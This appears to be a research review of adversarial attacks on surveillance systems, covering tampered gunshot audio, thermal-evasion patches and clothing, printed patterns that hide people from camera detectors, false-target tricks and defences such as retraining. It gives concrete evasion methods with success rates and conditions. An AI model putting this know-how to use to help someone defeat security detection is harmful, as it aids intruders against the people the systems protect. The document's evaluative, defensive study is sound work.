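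Synthetic sound is a newer possibility, since AI models can now generate a gunshot from a written description. *The First Environmental Sound Deepfake Detection Challenge* (Yin, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition to tell AI-generated sounds from real recordings. Teams submitted programs that scored four-second clips of everyday sounds. The organisers measured each program's equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the share of fake clips it accepts equals the share of real clips it rejects.

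The organisers' two baseline programs had error rates of 13% and 15% on clips from generators that were absent from the training data. The winning entry, which combined five models, had an error rate of 0.3%, and the best single model had one of 1.2%. The baselines did much worse on clips from one of these generators, TangoFlux, than on the others, with error rates of 19% and 20%, but the winning entry's error rate on TangoFlux clips was also 0.3%.

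These results are encouraging for a website that checks uploaded audio, but less useful for a microphone on a roof. All the clips were digital files. Playing a synthetic sound through a loudspeaker, across several hundred metres of air, to a sensor that discards high frequencies could remove the traces that identify it as synthetic. The programs also look for signs of artificial generation, which a replayed recording of a genuine gunshot does not contain.

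### Altering a recording so that the model mislabels it

Adding noise and replaying sounds are crude attacks compared with optimised changes to the audio. Subramanian and colleagues, whose white-box attacks on sound classifiers in 2019 were near-perfect, also altered instrument sounds to make a model give them chosen labels. Similar instruments were no easier to confuse than dissimilar ones. Making the model label a cello as a violin took about as much alteration as making it label a cello as a snare drum. A developer therefore can't use the similarity between sounds to predict which mistakes an attacker could cause.

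The same year, *SirenAttack* (Du, Ji and colleagues, 2019) focused specifically on hiding dangerous sounds. The method needed only the model's confidence score for each label, not access to its internals. It tried many candidate noises, kept the most promising and repeated the process, which took between about four and a half and ten minutes per clip on average. The models then classified gunshots as dog barks or children playing, and sirens as street music. Across three collections of sounds and three simple models, the attack produced the chosen label in 80% to 93% of cases. The researchers fed the files directly to the models and left attacks through the air for later work.

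Both studies attacked classifiers that give one label to a whole clip. Many surveillance models instead detect several overlapping sounds and mark when each begins and ends. Their output is a grid with a row for each type of sound and a column for each short moment, and the model marks the cells where it detects that sound. An attacker has to change the right cells without changing the others. If the attack hides a door opening from the model but also makes it label the surrounding speech as an alarm, somebody may notice.

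Su, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage Fools the Ear, Mute Hides the Truth*, designed an attack for this situation. Mirage inserts an event that did not happen, and Mute erases one that did. Both solve the same problem:

minimise over δ: L_adv(x + δ) + α·L_pre(x + δ)

Here x is the original recording and δ is the sound the attacker adds. δ has a fixed maximum strength and covers only the seconds in which the event is to appear or disappear. L_adv measures how far the chosen cells are from what the attacker wants. L_pre, the *preservation loss*, measures how much all the other cells have changed, and α sets its weight. The software finds δ with the same kind of white-box search that produces adversarial patches.

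The researchers tested the attack on two models, the older CRNN and the newer ATST-SED, using 1,000 clips from collections of street and household sounds. For a single three-second event, the attack changed 82% of the chosen cells on CRNN and 92% on ATST-SED, while disturbing 5.2% and 0.7% of the other cells. An earlier general-purpose attack changed more of the chosen cells, 91% and 99%, but disturbed 12.2% and 3.6% of the others. Adding the preservation loss therefore disturbed fewer of the other cells but also changed fewer of the chosen ones. With three edits in the same clip, Mirage and Mute still changed 83% and 97% of the chosen cells.

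Su and colleagues put more weight on editing precision, the share of all cells that end up as the attacker wants, including those meant to stay the same. The attack scored 94.6% on this measure for CRNN and 99.1% for ATST-SED. However, the published figures imply that the cells the attacker chose to change were only about 2% of the total for CRNN and 3% for ATST-SED, so an attack that did nothing would score about 98% and 97%. On CRNN, that is better than Mirage and Mute. The share of chosen cells changed is a much better guide to the danger, but it doesn't show whether an alarm would go off. If Mute erases 82% of a three-second event, the remaining half-second or so could still set one off, depending on how long a sound the system requires.

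Simple audio processing weakened the attack. Lowering the sampling rate and then restoring it, which removes high frequencies, cut the share of chosen cells that the attack changed from 92% to 51% on ATST-SED, but only from 82% to 72% on CRNN. Adding random noise cut it to 81% and 80% respectively. The researchers did not redesign the attack to get around these defences, so an attacker who did might do better.

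Su and colleagues tested Mute on digital files and report no tests with a loudspeaker and a microphone. Better sound quality alone wouldn't let Mute hide a break-in, because the software needs the recording x before it can calculate δ, and the exact sound of a window breaking doesn't exist until the window breaks. Mute as published suits someone who can alter audio between the microphone and the model, or edit a file before anyone analyses it. That person has already broken into the system and could perhaps delete the audio instead.

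### Altered audio through the air

Altered recordings usually stop fooling a recogniser when they are played aloud. Yakura and Sakuma (2018), in *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack*, attribute this to room echoes and noise from the loudspeaker and microphone. They still fooled a speech recogniser over the air by designing the alterations to work in unfamiliar rooms and with unfamiliar equipment. An attacker has some advantages against speech recognition, since the target is often a phone or smart speaker in the same room.

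The closest result for gunshots and similar sounds came in November 2026, from Torp, Niyigaba and Breuer's *Concept-Based Adversarial Audio*. Many audio systems build on the same few public models, known as CLAP, which learn to match sounds with written descriptions. An attacker can download these models and use them to develop attacks that may also work on a target that uses CLAP or something similar. The researchers prepared their attacks this way, without querying the target systems.

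They compared two methods. One adds a small disturbance to an existing recording, as in the earlier work. The other uses an AI sound generator to produce a new sound, such as a dog bark, and steers the output until CLAP misidentifies it. The researchers kept only results that at least one of two unrelated audio models still classified as the original kind of sound with 90% confidence. The generated sounds transferred much better to other models. In digital tests on Audio Flamingo 2, whose audio component shares no parameters with the public CLAP models, they caused errors on 69% and 61% of the clips in two collections that the model had previously labelled correctly. Small disturbances caused errors on 18% and 19%. The attacks could both disguise gunshots and create false ones. One system identified a gunshot as a hammer, and another described a barking dog as a gun firing at a target.

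Torp and colleagues then played the sounds through an inexpensive studio loudspeaker, outdoors in a noisy part of Hollywood and inside a car, and recorded them with an iPhone. Audio Flamingo 2 gave the label that the attacker wanted for 18% to 19% of the generated sounds. This shows that an optimised attack on a sound classifier can still work after the sound is played through the air and recorded with a cheap microphone, even if the attacker has no access to the target. However, one of the two collections has only ten categories, so random guessing would produce the attacker's label about 10% of the time. Audio Flamingo 2 also labelled only 40% to 49% of unaltered clips correctly.

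The targets were research models, and there is no public evidence that any gunshot detector uses CLAP. A shooter could not use the method to hide real gunfire, because it has to generate the sound from scratch, and the sound of a real shot comes from the gun. Causing false alarms is a more realistic use. The generated sound is meant to still sound like a bark or a splash to people, though the researchers have not yet checked this with listeners. That would help an attacker avoid suspicion on the street, but a human reviewer who played the clip would also hear a bark or a splash. An attacker who had to fool a reviewer would do better with a sound that people also mistake for a gunshot, such as a firework, which needs no optimisation.

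## Experiments on thermal detectors: heat sources, insulating patterns and clothing

To hide from a thermal detector, a person has to change how their body heat looks to the camera. An early physical attack, described in *Fooling thermal infrared pedestrian detectors in real world using small bulbs* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2021), added heat with bulbs mounted on a board to form a bright pattern. In recorded video, the board lowered the average precision of YOLOv3, an older open detector, by 34%. A blank board of the same size lowered it by 15%, so covering part of the body accounted for more than two-fifths of the effect.

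Bulbs need power, and their heat spreads and blurs the pattern. Later designs blocked body heat instead. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023) describes "infrared invisible clothing" from 2022, which had an insulating pattern similar to a QR code. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the group that made the clothing, reports that seven people took 15 days to make it and that the insulation was conspicuous on the outside. *HOTCOLD Block* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) combined plain warm and cool blocks on the body instead of using detailed patterns.

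Another approach is to change a surface's emissivity, which can make it look colder without cooling it. A pattern made this way keeps sharp edges because it doesn't depend on temperature differences. Some surfaces can change their emissivity electrically.

### Three attacks from 2026

In *Thermal Topology Collapse*, Hu, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried to design a single arrangement of cold patches that would hide any wearer. To make a clothing pattern that would work from every side, Zhu and colleagues designed it on a 3D model of a person covered with real thermal photographs. In *AdvDyn*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built a patch with switchable emissivity, so that a person moving from fields into a city could change the pattern to suit the background.

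| | Cold patches | Clothing | Emissivity patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study | Hu and colleagues | Zhu and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
| Detector | YOLOv3 | YOLOv9 | YOLOv5 |
| Threshold | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| People | Not stated | 8 | Not stated |
| Distance | 4.8–8.4 m | 3–7 m | 2–8 m |
| Viewing angles | Not stated | All round | Up to 45° to either side |
| Success rate | 93% | 80% indoors, 77% outdoors | 94% indoors, 82% in fields, 53% in cities |

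The table covers the main physical tests, and the last column gives results for a fixed version of the emissivity patch.

Hu and colleagues tested the cold patches digitally on nine detectors and five datasets, but their physical test used only one detector, one camera and 232 images. In the digital tests, the average success rate across detectors ranged from 53% to 78%, depending on the dataset. They designed a separate pattern for each pairing of detector and dataset, so "universal" in these tests means that one pattern works on many people, not on many systems. In the physical test, success fell from 100% at 6 metres to 85% at 8.4 metres. The same detector missed only 62% of people in digitally attacked street images, so the physical scenes were probably easier for the attacker.

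The researchers report no physical test of arbitrarily placed cold patches. Such a test would show how much the design matters. In a digital test, trying random designs and keeping the best one achieved 55%, compared with 62% for their search method.

The clothing study is stronger evidence because it has such a control. The same volunteers wore ordinary clothes, clothes with randomly placed insulation and the optimised clothes in the same positions, turning on the spot while a camera filmed them. Across 6,000 images, the detector missed 7% to 8% of people in ordinary clothes, 23% to 27% with random insulation and 77% to 80% with the optimised pattern. The arrangement itself added about 54 percentage points. In simulation, the attack's success fell slightly beyond a certain number of patches, and the group's earlier work found that fully insulated clothing had only a weak effect. A plausible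 reason is that an evenly cold person still has a human outline.

Chen and colleagues' results depended heavily on the background. A fixed patch designed for fields hid people in 91% of field images but only 31% of city images. One designed for cities hid them in 80% of city images and 69% of field images. In the abstract, the researchers credit switchable patches with success rates of up to 92%, but the highest rates came from these fixed patches. The switchable device reached 82% in fields and 56% in cities with the matching pattern, compared with 69% and 42% with the wrong one. These percentages are consistent with samples of about 50 images per setting, which would be too few to establish either gain on its own. The device cannot yet sense its surroundings and choose a pattern, which the researchers leave for future work.

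### How much depends on the threshold

A score of 0.6 counts as a missed person at Zhu and colleagues' threshold but as a detection at the other two. In *Unleashing the Representational Power of Fourier Shapes for Attacking Infrared Object Detection*, Yong, Wang and colleagues (2026) reproduced an earlier attack and found that it succeeded about 95% of the time at a threshold of 0.8 but 10% of the time at 0.6, because it had lowered the detector's scores only slightly.

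They then designed a single cold shape with a smooth outline and tested it on a person walking towards the camera. The table gives the share of frames in which YOLOv3 missed the person.

| Distance | Threshold 0.1 | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35–45 m | 10% | 92% | 100% |
| 25–35 m | 11% | 60% | 88% |
| 15–25 m | 4% | 16% | 31% |

At the lowest threshold, the detector still found the person about nine times in ten. An operator could therefore undo most of the attack's effect by lowering the threshold, but this would cause more false alarms, and the study gives no count of them.

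The attack worked better at long range, where the detector had less detail to use. Ordinary misses probably explain little of this, because the detector consistently found a second person without the shape at 20 to 40 metres. Zhu and colleagues' clothing, by contrast, quickly lost its effect beyond 8 metres as its many small patches blurred together. A single large shape survives blurring better, but the distances in the two studies are not directly comparable because they used different cameras.

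Average precision can show almost no sign of this kind of attack. Yong and colleagues' digital attack lowered YOLOv3's scores by 0.72 on average, but its average precision fell only from 100% to 91%. Average precision depends on how the detector ranks its candidates, and the ranking barely changes when all the scores fall together.

### Movement, weather and time

Movement weakened the attack. At 20 metres and a threshold of 0.5, Yong and colleagues' shape hid a person standing still at night in 96% of frames, and a moving person by day in 74%. The rate dropped to 48% when the camera shook and 44% when the camera moved. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026) explains that the pixels of common uncooled thermal cameras take time to warm up and cool down, so moving objects leave a trail. This smear can soften the edges of a pattern, which is probably one reason the attack weakened.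 Most security cameras are fixed, so the results for a moving person are more relevant.

The clothing worked almost equally well in sunshine, cloud and fog, hiding people in 78%, 76% and 75% of images. Hot weather is a greater problem, because above about 30 °C the insulating patches approach body temperature and the pattern fades. Zhu and colleagues give this as one reason the success rate was lower outdoors, but they report no separate figure for hot days. Over five hours of wear, the success rate fell from 83% to 78%.

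Posture mattered more. Crossed arms covered part of the pattern and reduced the success rate from 81% to 61% for people standing, and from 78% to 56% for people sitting. Carrying a box or bag in front of the chest would presumably have a similar effect.

All four hiding studies from 2026 attacked open research models, and none attacked a commercial security product. The researchers typically trained or adapted the models on public thermal images of streets. They also counted missed people image by image, which Dela Cruz and colleagues consider a poor guide to how complete surveillance systems perform.

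### Why simple shapes transfer between models

Thermal images have one brightness value per pixel and usually low resolution. Hu and colleagues argue that attacks on them should therefore use large, smooth shapes, because fine patterns are hard to reproduce in heat. Without colour or much texture, different detectors must also rely on similar cues, such as the unbroken warmth of the torso and the outline of the body. A cold shape across the torso disrupts those cues for many models. Maps of the image areas that most influenced YOLOv3 fit this account, showing a strong response to the torso that became weak and scattered under attack.

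The pattern designed on YOLOv3 succeeded 59% to 63% of the time on three other convolutional models, which interpret an image by building up from small neighbouring areas. It succeeded only 14% and 26% of the time on two transformers, which relate distant parts of an image to each other. These figures probably overstate how well the pattern transfers, because the researchers seem to have tested the other models only on images where the attack had already worked on YOLOv3. The percentages match fractions of 98 images or fewer, and 98 successes out of 157 images would give the attack's 62% success rate on YOLOv3.

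Patterns also transferred unevenly between models in the other studies. Chen and colleagues' pattern hid people from YOLOv5 in 81% of digital tests but from the newer YOLOv8 in only 24%. Zhu and colleagues' clothing, designed on YOLOv9 alone, hid wearers from YOLOv8 in 50% of physical tests and from the transformer DINO in 19%. Their new pattern, designed against three different models together, raised these rates to 68% and 57%, although the three did not include YOLOv8 or DINO. Designing against several models makes a pattern less likely to rely on the quirks of one, so keeping the choice of model secret gives a defender limited protection.

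It is less clear that simpler shapes are inherently better at fooling detectors. Hu and colleagues found that allowing more complicated curves reduced success from 62% to between 39% and 47%. Yong and colleagues found that more complex outlines generally strengthened the attack, with smaller gains beyond a certain point. Hu and colleagues searched using only the detector's scores, while Yong and colleagues calculated from inside the model how each change to the outline would affect the result. A search that uses only scores can easily miss good designs when there are many possibilities, so the drop in success that Hu and colleagues found may be due more to their search method than to the detectors. Simple shapes still have the practical advantage of being easier to make accurately.

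### Why image repair helps less than retraining

Some defences are meant to repair an image before the detector processes it. Smoothing filters average neighbouring pixels, which can erase speckled patterns but leaves a large cold area almost unchanged. *Inpainting* replaces a suspicious area with plausible content. A smooth cold shape can look like a fold in clothing, so the software may not identify all of it as an attack. Even if it does, the replacement is a guess, because the camera never recorded the body heat behind the shape.

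In digital tests, inpainting reduced the success rate of Hu and colleagues' attack from 86% to 66%. Smoothing reduced the success rate of Zhu and colleagues' attack from 86% to 82%, and the best repair method they tried reduced it to 76%.

The best result came from Hu and colleagues, who retrained YOLOv3 on a mixture of attacked and clean images and cut the attack's success rate from 86% to 28%. When they redesigned the pattern against the retrained detector, the rate rose only to 37%. Zhu and colleagues' retraining lowered the success rate only from 86% to 75%, and they did not redesign the clothing afterwards, so an adaptive attacker might succeed more often.

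The share of attacked images in the training data may explain much of the difference. Hu and colleagues used five attacked images for every clean one, while Zhu and colleagues used one for every nine clean images. Zhu and colleagues kept the share low because raising it to two in ten reduced average precision on clean images by more than ten points. Hu and colleagues do not report how their much larger share affected ordinary detection or false alarms, so their defence may have made either substantially worse.

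Zhu and colleagues also tried ordinary data augmentation, adding randomly placed black patches to the training images. This reduced the attack's success rate to 77%, nearly as large a reduction as training on the optimised pattern gave. At least at that low share of altered images, most of the benefit came from showing the detector partly covered people and didn't require simulating the attack.

### Creating a false warm target

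False warm targets already occur naturally. *Addressing environmental and atmospheric challenges for capturing high-precision thermal infrared data* (2018) reports a test of counting people from drones in which hot ground, hot rocks and hot or reflective branches all triggered false detections. A person looking at the images could tell these apart from people.

Researchers have studied deliberate false targets much less than hiding. *Can Autonomous Vehicles Keep Their Cool?* (Aaryan and Zhou, 2026) surveys thirteen works on heat-related attacks. Three of them concern what a thermal camera records, and only one of those three created false targets. That study, *The Heat is On* (Bhupathiraju, Xie and colleagues, 2026), exploited the way thermal cameras process images. It tested three commercial cameras intended for vehicles and drones, with three open detectors.

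One weakness is calibration, in which a thermal camera regularly estimates errors in its own pixels and subtracts them from later images. If a hot object is in view during calibration, the software can record some of its heat as an error. The camera keeps subtracting that heat after the object has gone, which leaves a dark copy of the object in the image until a later calibration removes it. When the object had a human outline, the detectors reported a pedestrian, even though the shape looked colder than its surroundings. In tests from a car at 40 km/h, the false pedestrian appeared in at least 92%, 84% and 55% of images, depending on the camera.

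This result may not carry over to security cameras. Bhupathiraju and colleagues note that vehicle cameras often calibrate with the scene in view, whereas fixed surveillance cameras more commonly close a shutter first. The closed shutter should keep an outside heat source from contaminating the calibration, though it also briefly blocks the camera's view.

Reflections inside the lens can also produce a second image of a hot object elsewhere in the frame. With a stationary camera, human-shaped reflections fooled the detectors in 61% to 100% of night-time images. When the camera moved slowly towards the source, the success rate fell to between 24% and 76%, depending on the detector. A hood around the lens can limit these reflections but narrows the view, which may be more acceptable for surveillance than for driving.

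In the same study, a hot object placed elsewhere in view also hid real people from the detectors. This attack exploits the way cameras rescale brightness in each frame. Suppose a camera shows the coldest point as black (0) and the hottest as white (255), and the background reads 100, a person 180 and the hottest object 200. The person then has a brightness of 204. Adding an object that reads 900 lowers the person's brightness to about 26, close to the black background. In the stationary outdoor tests, the detectors missed the pedestrian in every image from two of the three cameras. They still made some detections with the third camera, which processes images differently. Unlike a patch, this attack requires nothing on the person's body, but it puts a conspicuous hot spot in the image.

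Bhupathiraju and colleagues changed the image processing to detect and exclude extreme hot spots. This reduced the loss of average precision from 50% to 4%. Related methods removed all the false targets in their outdoor tests. The defence acts before the image reaches the detector, so the detector doesn't need retraining. It cannot restore heat that clothing blocks, and it addresses processing errors rather than real warm objects.

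None of these experiments tested the most obvious false-alarm attack on a guarded site, which is to place a warm, human-shaped object in view of a security camera. The attack needs no flaw in the camera, which would correctly record the object's heat and shape. Armies use heated decoys on the same principle, but wartime use gives no controlled measure of how often one would trigger a security detector.

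## Experiments on camera detectors: printed patterns, clothing and changing scenes

In 2019, Thys and colleagues designed a pattern to hide people from the person detector YOLOv2 when printed on a board about 40 centimetres wide and held in front of the body. They measured its effect by pasting it onto photographs of pedestrians. At a threshold of 0.4, YOLOv2 found 26% of the people it had found without the pattern. It found 87% when a square of random noise was in the same place, so covering part of the body explained only a small share of the effect.

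The researchers also filmed people holding the printed board. The detector often missed the holder, but they gave no count of successes and failures. The board had to be held in the right position, because the software had always placed the pattern at the centre of the body during the design. The pattern also worked poorly against Faster R-CNN, a detector with a different structure. Thys and colleagues suggested printing such a pattern on a T-shirt, and much of the later work has followed that idea.

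### From a board to a whole outfit

Wearing a pattern on the chest leaves the hands free, but a single patch there still works only from the front. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* presents TriPatch, an attack that uses a printed square 24 centimetres wide. The patch lowers the scores of the detector's candidate boxes, pushes the boxes away from the person and interferes with the step that merges overlapping boxes. In the 20-trial tests, the wearer stood 0.5, 1 or 1.5 metres from the camera, either facing it or turned 30 degrees to one side. The patch worked best when the wearer faced the camera.

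*Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) describes a test with more movement, in which a camera in an approaching car filmed a person with an A4 sheet on their chest. The detector found the person with a confidence above 0.9 when the sheet was blank, and missed them when it carried the attack pattern. The blank sheet was a proper control, but the test involved only one person on one road.

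Clothing can put the pattern on every side of the body. In *AdvTiles*, Wang, Long and colleagues (2026) designed camouflage for a shirt and trousers from 76 small tiles, using software to choose the shapes on each tile and the arrangement. To compare it with earlier attacks, they dressed a 3D model of a person in each pattern, rendered it from many directions against street backgrounds, and ran YOLOv5 on the images. The 2019 pattern, used as a single patch, hid the figure 12.6% of the time, about the same as random camouflage (12.8%). Repeating the 2019 pattern across the whole outfit raised this to 62%.

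Coverage explains much of the newer attacks' success too. The success rate of a recent patch called AdvReal rose from 72.5% to 97.2% when it covered the outfit, close to AdvTiles' 97.5%. The main advance in AdvTiles is that it looks like ordinary camouflage. On real clothing, it hid the wearer more than 90% of the time at most angles around a full circle, while the detector almost always found people in normal camouflage.

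Distance weakened the attack considerably. The figures below come from the rendered images.

| Distance | AdvTiles | Random camouflage | Difference, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 96% | 17% | 79 |
| 4.5 m | 94% | 24% | 70 |
| 6 m | 93% | 30% | 63 |
| 7.5 m | 72% | 30% | 42 |
| 9 m | 61% | 32% | 29 |

At 9 metres, the detector missed a third of the figures even in random camouflage, which accounts for more than half of the attack's apparent success. The images were only 416 pixels wide. A sharper camera would show both the person and the pattern in more detail, so the distances at which the attack weakens don't carry over directly to other cameras.

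### Cameras mounted high up

Security cameras often look down from a wall or pole, so a pattern on the chest looks squashed, the head and shoulders may cover part of it, and folds in the fabric distort the rest. In *AdvSerial*, Huang, Ren and colleagues (2026) designed clothing for this view by rendering people from above in many poses, including continuous sequences of movement. In physical tests, the clothing succeeded 74.8% of the time against YOLOv5, and the detector's average confidence fell from 84% to 39%. That average lies between two common thresholds, 30% and 50%, so the success rate probably depends heavily on which one the operator chooses.

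In *Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion*, Zhou, Chan and colleagues (2025) also designed clothing for raised cameras and tested it on whole videos of people walking. Their shirt, trousers and hat hid the wearer from YOLOv3 in 95% of frames on average across 2,160 simulated videos, and in 86% across 200 real clips.

The attack is less effective if one detection is enough to raise an alarm. By the researchers' strict measure, the wearer stayed hidden throughout 74% of the simulated videos but only 40% of the real clips, so the detector probably found the wearer in at least one frame of most real clips. Between simulation and reality, the share of frames in which the wearer was hidden fell by less than 9 percentage points, while the share of videos in which the wearer stayed hidden throughout fell by 34.

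In the physical tests, the wearer was hidden in 86% of frames with the patterned hat but only 62% without it, probably because the head is an important cue for the detector, especially from above. Clothing designed without simulating how cloth hangs and moves hid the wearer in 57% of frames, and for the entire clip in only 2% of clips.

The comparison with older clothing is harder to interpret. In simulation, with the camera looking down at 40 degrees, the new outfit hid people in 87% of frames, while four earlier attacks hid them in 7% to 67%. At 70 degrees, even the weakest of the four appeared to hide people in 53% of frames. A plausible explanation is that YOLOv3 often misses people at that angle whatever they wear, since older patterns designed mostly for eye-level cameras are unlikely to work better from above. The comparison of camera angles included no ordinary clothes, so it can't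 confirm this.

### Detectors the attacker did not design for

To measure transfer, the TriPatch researchers designed patches on eight detectors, pasted them onto photographs and tested each patch on all eight. Average precision fell below 45% in every pairing, from a baseline they defined as 100%. Their table and text are inconsistent about which model in each pairing was the target, so the results don't show which detectors best resist patches designed on other models.

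Zhou and colleagues measured transfer with real clothing. The outfit designed on YOLOv3 hid people in 84% of frames from the newer YOLOv8 and in 63% from Deformable DETR, a transformer. In simulated video it had hidden people from Deformable DETR in 91% of frames, so printing and filming weakened the attack much more on this model than on YOLOv3. Digital transfer scores may therefore be too optimistic even when an attack works well on its original target. Wang and colleagues' digital results for AdvTiles also varied by model. A pattern designed on YOLOv8 hid the figure 97% of the time from one detector not used in the design and 63% of the time from another.

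Transformers also looked somewhat harder to fool in MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues' *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026). Their attack needs only the detector's scores and designs a separate patch for each image. In digital tests, it suppressed the main object in 78% of images on YOLOv5, 90% on Faster R-CNN and 59% on the transformer YOLOS. An attacker could rarely use it against a live camera, because the scene would change before the search for a patch finished.

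*A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (Liang, Luo and Yuan, October 2026) made a more direct comparison of eleven models, including five small vision-language models. A vision-language model takes a written request, such as to find the person in an image, and can reply with the coordinates of a box. The researchers used full knowledge of each model's workings to design a separate patch for it, then pasted the patch onto 331 new photographs of one person each.

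They also pasted a plain grey square of the same size onto each photograph. They counted an attack as successful only if the model found the person behind the grey square but not behind the patch. This excludes failures caused only by covering the body. The table shows eight of the eleven models.

| Model | Type | Person not correctly located | No box at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11s | Convolutional | 78% | 73% |
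| RT-DETRv2 | Transformer | 62% | 54% |
| YOLO-World | Detector with written labels | 18% | 16% |
| InternVL3-2B | Vision-language | 58% | 57% |
| PaliGemma 2-3B | Vision-language | 55% | 53% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | Vision-language | 20% | 0% |
| LFM2.5-VL-3B | Vision-language | 14% | 0% |
| MiniCPM-V 4.6 | Vision-language | 9% | 1% |

A model's type was a poor guide to its vulnerability. Two of the vision-language models failed about as often as the transformer detector, while YOLO-World did better than most of the models in the table. The transformer's result was close to the 65% for another recent YOLO model in the test, which suggests that transformers have no general protection against patches designed for them. They may have done better in the transfer tests partly because the attackers had optimised those patches for other models.

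The last column matters most for an intruder alarm. Three of the vision-language models almost always returned a box under attack, though sometimes in the wrong place. Liang and colleagues think a misplaced box could be more dangerous than a missing one, because a robot or car might act on it with no sign that anything is wrong. But for an alarm that only needs to detect whether somebody is present, a misplaced box is safer than a missing one because it still triggers a response.

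That advantage may not be real, however. The researchers asked each vision-language model for one box per image, and every image contained a person. A model that returns a box whenever asked would score 0% in the last column, but it would also raise an alarm in an empty corridor. The test had no empty scenes, so it can't rule this out. The three models may also have done well because the attack was poorly suited to them. It made the start of a box less likely in the model's reply, and a different attack might exploit a weakness that this one missed.

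The results also changed with the setting. On street images from a moving vehicle, the attack's success rate rose from 78% to 86% against YOLO11s but fell from 55% to 15% against PaliGemma. All these patches were digital, so it is unknown which would still work when printed.

### Patterns that make a detector see something absent

False-alarm patterns have a long history, but there is much less physical evidence for them than for hiding patterns. An early study, *Spoofing 2D Face Detection* (2016), produced images that people did not recognise as faces but that Viola-Jones, an older face-detection method, often detected as faces. The study simulated the effects of printing and filming instead of testing the images with a camera. MohajerAnsari and colleagues' review of earlier attacks includes DPatch, a patch published two years later and also tested digitally. It could make a detector report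 the patch itself as an object and ignore everything else in the image.

This kind of patch failed completely in a physical test. In *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022), researchers fixed printed patches, about 1.2 metres square, to the roof of a Jeep and filmed it from above. On digital images, the patches had produced many false detections and stopped the detector from finding real objects nearby. Once printed, they produced no false detections, and the detector still found the Jeep. The result concerns a particular set of patches, but it shows that false detections seen in digital tests can disappear when the patches are printed.

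Printed patterns can more easily change the label of an object that is really there. MohajerAnsari and colleagues put a printed patch on a bottle and photographed it with the camera about half a metre away. YOLOv5 labelled the bottle a chair in one view and a television in another. When they moved the patch to two other bottles, the detector still reported a bottle both times but drew the box in the wrong place. With four photographs in all, this is only a pilot. It also leaves open whether an attacker could choose the false label, which would matter to anyone trying to make a harmless object register as a gun. (The 3D-printed turtle that passed for a rifle did have a chosen label, but it fooled an image classifier, which does not have to find the object first.)

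Some hiding patterns cause false alarms by accident. Wang and colleagues report both the share of people that YOLOv5 found and the share of its detections that were correct. These figures imply about 86 false person detections per 100 people for the single AdvReal patch, compared with about 8 for AdvTiles and 2 for random camouflage. Some of these may be badly placed boxes on the wearer's own body. Either way, a system that reacts to any "person" box would often still raise an alarm, even though the wearer counts as hidden in the study. A hiding pattern's success rate can therefore overstate the danger to an alarm system if it replaces one correct box with several wrong ones.

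Dela Cruz and colleagues point out that attackers could use false detections to flood a system and distract its operators. These experiments don't show that an abstract printed pattern can reliably cause such detections with a real camera. A life-size photograph of a person would be a simpler decoy, since it already contains a person's visual cues and needs no optimisation. A guard who looked at the camera image would easily spot the photograph, but the same is true of many of the optimised patterns.

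### Attacks on the camera itself

An attacker can also interfere with the camera instead of changing the scene. *Banshee* (Li, Brewington and colleagues, 2026) studied drone cameras on motorised mounts that cancel out the drone's movements. Sound can make the mount's motion sensor register false movement, so the mount turns the camera to compensate, and the software that follows a person may then lose them or switch to somebody else. This succeeded in 93.6% of simulated trials, four-fifths of them by switching the target, and in 95.5% of real tests, some with a commercial drone in flight. The main scenario assumes that the attacker can study an identical mount and has had physical access to the drone. A camera bolted to a wall has no such mount. *The Translucent Patch* (2020) describes a mostly transparent sticker on the lens that hides one type of object while leaving others detectable.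 This also requires access to the camera, and somebody who can reach the lens could cover it instead, although that would be easier to notice.

### How far one success carries

A pattern that works in one photograph may fail in other conditions, and printing alone is enough to make some patches fail. In *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025), researchers generated patches digitally with the default settings of a public toolkit, then used them beside real objects. YOLOv3's average confidence in five objects, including a car, a bottle and a cup, fell only from 0.96 to 0.88. A patch that still works after printing may work only from certain positions.

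Yuan and Zhang call the set of conditions in which a patch works its *operational envelope*. In an invented example that ignores the camera's height, a patch on the front of a suitcase hides it from a camera up to 5 metres away, as long as the camera is within 30 degrees of straight ahead. Somebody wheels the suitcase down a corridor towards a camera that stands 2 metres to one side of their path. The patch starts working when the suitcase is 4.6 metres short of drawing level with the camera, and stops at about 3.5 metres, when the angle passes 30 degrees. It therefore works for just over a metre, or less than a second at walking pace. A photograph taken during that time would show the patch working, but the camera would have a clear view of the suitcase for most of its approach.

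Yuan and Zhang's method, AdvScene, rebuilds a real scene in 3D from ordinary photographs, because photographing a patch from every position would take too long. The software designs a patch for one chosen view, attaches it to an object in the 3D scene, and renders the scene from any other position. In these renderings, the patch shrinks and tilts with the object's surface.

The researchers checked the method against photographs of printed patches in seven real scenes, the same photographs they used to test pasted-on patches. The table shows how often the attack worked in the photographs, in the 3D scenes and with pasted-on patches.

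| Distance | Viewing angle | Photographs | 3D scenes | Pasted-on patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | Under 15° | 63% | 59% | 50% |
| Under 1 m | 15–45° | 30% | 32% | 58% |
| Under 1 m | Over 45° | 0.2% | 0% | 60% |
| 1–3 m | Under 15° | 61% | 64% | 44% |
| 1–3 m | 15–45° | 49% | 53% | 47% |
| 1–3 m | Over 45° | 67% | 62% | 56% |
| Over 3 m | Under 15° | 25% | 42% | 14% |
| Over 3 m | 15–45° | 20% | 35% | 8% |

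Yuan and Zhang report 99.30% agreement with reality for the 3D scenes and 93.54% for pasted-on patches. These scores compare only the overall success rates (45.96% in the 3D scenes and 45.26% in the photographs), so an overestimate in one row can cancel an underestimate in another. The average error across the eight rows is a better measure of the difference. It is about 6 percentage points for the 3D scenes and 19 for the pasted-on patches.

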